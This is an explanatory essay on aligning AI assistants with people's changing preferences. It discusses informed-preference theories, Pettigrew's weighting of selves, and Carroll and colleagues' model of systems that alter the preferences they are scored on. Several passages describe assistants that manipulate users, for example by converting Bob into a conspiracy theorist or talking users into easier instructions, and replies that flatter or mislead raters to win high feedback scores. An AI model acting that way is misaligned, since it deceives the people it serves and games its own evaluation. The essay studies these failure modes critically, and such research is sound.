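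*Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws. Matthieu Queloz has objected to a similar proposal for personal AI advisers, because a powerful company could use the adviser to manipulate its user. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that his design should rule out third-party interference if developers honour it, but Queloz is largely worried about developers who would not honour it.

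### What she would want if she knew more

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. In a 1977 essay, he defined true preferences as the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Peter Railton refined the idea in 1986 by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller who feels ill wants milk because he doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of him would want him to want clear liquids.

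The best argument for this view is that people often give instructions based on false beliefs and are glad when someone corrects them. If Alice's doctor has sent her a message saying she can eat what she likes, and she hasn't read it yet, the assistant should tell her before holding her to her diet.

Nobody can observe what Alice would want if she knew everything. Carroll and colleagues point out that the ideal conditions philosophers describe are unattainable, since one well-known version requires the observer to be omniscient. Someone therefore has to guess, and a designer's guess may reflect what the designer thinks is sensible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some changes aren't corrections. Alice may come to care more about pleasure and less about a long life without learning any new fact or fixing any mistake. Her informed preferences would then have changed too, and the assistant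 would still have to decide which ones to follow.

Stated reasons are the most useful evidence here because the assistant can check whether a reason such as "because of my blood pressure" still holds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation. An instruction Alice gave after a week of thought would then count for more than one she typed late at night, though people can think for a long time and still be wrong.

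### Weighing past, present and future selves

Parfit also described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He has socialist ideals, so he signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke. Because he expects his ideals to fade, he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. His wife may feel that the young man she promised is no longer there to release her. If Alice's earlier and later selves are also two different people, her assistant could weigh what each of them wants.

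Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves:

V(a) = Σₜ wₜ · uₜ(a)

Here uₜ(a) is how good option a is by the standards of the self at time t, and wₜ is that self's weight. Suppose the Alice who gave the instruction rates refusing 5 points above ordering, the hungry Alice of the present rates ordering 8 points above refusing, and tomorrow's Alice will rate refusing 4 points above ordering. With equal weights, refusing scores a third of a point higher. If the hungry Alice counts double, ordering scores 1.75 points higher.

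This approach can explain why people care about their past promises and their future regrets. But the answer depends on the weights, and Alice's preferences don't determine what those should be. The scores must also be on a common scale, although no version of Alice has been able to compare her own 8 with another version's 5. Carroll and colleagues add that if the weights change at every decision, the plan can be inconsistent. For example, the assistant might refuse a request on Monday for the sake of a future Alice, then give that Alice no weight on Friday.

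Alice's future preferences also depend on what the assistant does today. She may be glad of her new habits if it refuses to order for a year, but just as content with her old ones if it keeps ordering. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist proposes that people consider each self they might become and how that self would judge the life it would have. But this approach can favour becoming someone who is easy to please.

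To apply such a theory, the assistant would need statements Alice made at several times and some measure of how strongly she felt. Her predictions and regrets are relevant to the weights on her future preferences, although people often predict their own tastes badly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that the feedback does not change after developers collect it. In Pettigrew's terms, current training methods therefore give all the weight to past preferences.

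### When the assistant can change the preference

So far, the assistant has only had to choose among preferences. Carroll and colleagues study the harder case in which its actions also change the person's preferences. They start with a Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. Each action changes the situation and earns a reward, and the system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest total reward.

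Their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ. This covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's action affects which one comes next:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and the primes mark the next step. The model doesn't specify which of a person's reward functions should score an action. Bob's reward function on Monday and his reward function on Friday can score the same action differently, even if the action happens on neither day.

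In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. He scores the two actions as follows:

| Bob's state | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob never wants to see such material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he later returns to his original state. Over ten steps, starting from the original Bob, the totals depend on which preference does the scoring:

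| Preference used for scoring | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| The one he holds at each step | 100 | 800 |
| The one he started with | 100 | −1,000 |
| The one he ends with | 100 | 1,000 |

If each step counts by the preference Bob holds at the time, converting him loses 100 points once and then gains 100 at every later step. Conversion therefore gives a higher total than leaving him alone if there are at least three steps. Raising the original Bob's dislike from 100 to 1,000 points would increase that minimum to thirteen. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a class of cases in which a single, irreversible influence is possible. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the influence than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always exert it.

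Scoring by the initial preference protects the original Bob. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, always showing him conspiracy material earns 1,000 points over ten steps, and leaving him alone loses 1,000. Even if he later lost interest by chance, the system would score higher by converting him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences periodically might not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy material.

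Raising the original Bob's score would not solve the problem, even if the numbers are arbitrary and conversion is very bad for him. If he could raise his score to prevent his conversion, the converted Bob could raise his own in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. When the scores of different selves are added up, each self has the same incentive to exaggerate that people who share an assistant have.

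### Eight ways to score the assistant

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system. They test them on Bob and on several other cases, including one adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he isn't pursuing it and would dislike the life once he had it. His assistant could motivate him to start. The table shows what the best policy does under each objective:

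| Objective | Bob, starting in his original state | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Use the preference held at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Use the final preference | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Use the initial preference | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Use the preferences he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Use the preference held at each step, but forbid any influence | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
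| Look only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Use one privileged preference throughout | Depends on the preference | Depends on the preference |
| Act only if every possible preference favours it over inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Five of the eight produce influence that Carroll and colleagues consider undesirable in at least one of the two cases. Scoring by Derek's initial preference pushes him into a life he will hate, because the ambitious Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. Scoring by the preferences he would have had without the system gives the same result, because he would have stayed ambitious. Using one privileged preference works if the designer picks the right one, but the designer still has to determine which one is right.

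A system that plans only one step ahead can't plan a long campaign of persuasion, but it can also miss harms that arrive later. Clickbait gets an immediate click but erodes the user's trust over time, so this system will use it when one that planned further ahead would not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

The two objectives that leave both men alone do so by favouring inaction. Forbidding all influence rules out education and therapy, where changing people is often the purpose. The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows some influence. A policy π must satisfy

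EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ the person could come to have

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that couldn't be improved for one preference without making things worse for another. Reminding Maria of a refund deadline would probably pass, because she would welcome it whether she is cautious or delegating. But if her possible preferences disagree enough, only doing nothing passes.

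Another of their examples shows a possible drawback of that. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the system to convert Bob, and no objective that uses only the scores and the transitions can produce both results. The mathematics is the same in both cases, as it was with the relabelled model of Maria, so the difference must come from a judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

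These small, invented cases show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that readers may disagree with their verdicts. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. An assistant may only need to make trade-offs that people find acceptable.

The failures still matter in practice because common training methods resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time score each moment by the user's preference at that moment. When developers train language models on human feedback, people usually judge a reply after reading it, which is closer to using the final preference. A reply that flatters or misleads the rater can therefore earn a high score.

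### What influence does to inference

In Maria's original model, she switches from cautious to delegating with probability 0.1 each week, whatever the assistant does. If the assistant can influence her, the transition probabilities depend on its action uₜ:

aᵢⱼ(uₜ) = P(state j next week | state i this week, action uₜ)

Suppose that after Maria's second "ask", the assistant keeps telling her how much time she would save by not checking its work, and that this raises the probability of a switch to 0.5. When she says "go ahead" in week three, the filtered probability that she is delegating is 0.87, compared with 0.48 in the original model. The assistant is right to be more confident about what she wants now, but because that added confidence comes from its having been persuading her, it doesn't show that acting on her new preference would serve her values.

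An assistant that ignores its own influence will also learn the wrong transition probabilities. If it tried to persuade Maria in half of her cautious weeks, she would switch with an average probability of 0.3, and it would conclude that she changes her mind easily. To estimate what she would do if left alone, it needs a record of what it did each week, including enough weeks in which it didn't try to persuade her.

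Similarly, Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing a person if it leads to a different distribution of preference histories than doing nothing would. Suppose Maria starts out cautious and returns from delegating to cautious with probability 0.1 a week, whether or not the assistant campaigns. After ten weeks, she would be delegating with probability 0.45 if the assistant had left her alone and 0.83 if it had campaigned every week. Measuring this difference would show that the assistant had an effect, but not whether the effect was good for her.

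Maria's later approval is weak evidence that the change was good for her. Suppose that when people change their minds without persuasion, 90% of those for whom the change was good later say they are glad of it, and so do 20% of those for whom it was bad. Hearing that Maria is glad then raises the probability that the change was good from 0.5 to 0.82. If the persuasion also changes how people judge the result, so that 80% of those for whom it was bad say they are glad, the same statement raises the probability only to 0.53. In the extreme case of Bob, everyone the system converts approves, so approval is no evidence that the change was good.

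The same problem arises for nudges, which are small changes in how an institution presents choices, made to steer people's decisions. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew replied that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing their judgment, and suggested requiring their approval both before and after the nudge. That requirement would protect Bob but also rule out Diana's trainer. For Maria's approval to be meaningful, an assistant should therefore ask for it before it begins to persuade her, and record her answer.

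There is still little direct evidence of how far assistants shift people's lasting preferences. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 participants talk to AI assistants with particular opinions and personalities. Participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and rated them as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching an assistant's personality to the participant's had little or no effect, except that introverts rated introverted assistants as less trustworthy and competent.

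People can call an assistant persuasive without having changed their minds. To measure a change, researchers would have to record people's views before the conversations and some time after, and compare them with a group that had no conversations. But the ratings do suggest that if developers reward an assistant for high ratings, it may learn to agree with its users. Agreement from a source they trust could then strengthen the opinions they already have. That would be more like lock-in than like Bob's conversion, and it would be harder to notice because the users' statements wouldn't change.

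*Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns of a slower effect, in which people come to depend emotionally on AI therapists and AI romantic partners. It argues that developers should measure how a system changes people's preferences over time and limit that influence, as well as checking whether the system satisfies their current preferences. Measuring the change is easier than setting the limits, which requires the same judgment that distinguished Diana's case from Bob's.

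### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these difficulties come from treating preferences as the target. In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons, so a preference alone doesn't explain why an assistant should serve it. A bare ranking of two options also doesn't show how the preference should extend to a new situation.

Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where they risk severe poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may have no preference between the two without being indifferent, because the options are good in such different ways. An assistant that had to maximise a single score would pick one anyway and might steer the person towards it.

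A person's preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no way to choose among a person's successive preferences without some further standard, and they propose that an assistant should aim to meet that standard. For an assistant that serves one person, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, which society would have to work out and agree on. In their sketch, this assistant admits when it is unsure what the person wants and helps with hard choices but leaves them to the person. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating those values, and may put them ahead of an immediate request.

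They argue that developers already do something like this. When people rate a language model's replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, they are mostly judging whether the replies meet a standard, not reporting what they want for themselves. They also accept that matching preferences works well enough for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against comfort. Most of Maria's bookings are narrow tasks like these. Alice's request looks like a narrow task too, but it conflicts with what she wants for her life as a whole.

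Carroll and colleagues offer a partial reply. In their framework, a reward function need not represent preferences and can encode instructions, well-being, informed preferences or even social norms, as long as it can depend on the whole history of events. On this view, the difficulty is choosing what to reward, and renaming the target doesn't remove it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that the name affects what data developers collect. A developer who thinks the target is a preference will ask users what they like, while one who thinks it is a standard will ask what a good assistant would do.

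A stronger reply is that the ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle Alice's case either. Respect for her autonomy favours ordering the food, but respect for her lasting values may favour refusing. People who judge assistants would probably disagree about which matters more, and their judgments could change over time, as hers did. If they agreed, the standard would have some legitimacy that a designer's private choice lacks, but Alice might still reject it.

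An assistant that adds up its success across all the instructions it might receive can score higher by talking users into giving easier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest building systems that rank their options under any given schedule of instructions but don't rank one schedule against another, which could reduce this incentive. If the same approach were applied to preferences, Bob's system would look for the best way to serve him in each state, without counting his conversion as a gain. It might still convert him by accident, because it wouldn't count his conversion as a loss either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it is unclear how to build such systems at scale.

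Even if they are right about the target, an assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers, as they acknowledge, but it would use what it learns differently. When Alice first asks it to refuse fast food, a good assistant could ask what it should do if she later changes her mind. She might say that withdrawing the request should take effect only the next morning, or only if she gives a reason. Her answer would still be a preference she held at one time, and she could come to regret it. But the assistant would then have her own instructions for choosing between her earlier and later wishes, given before she was hungry and before the assistant had any chance to persuade her.
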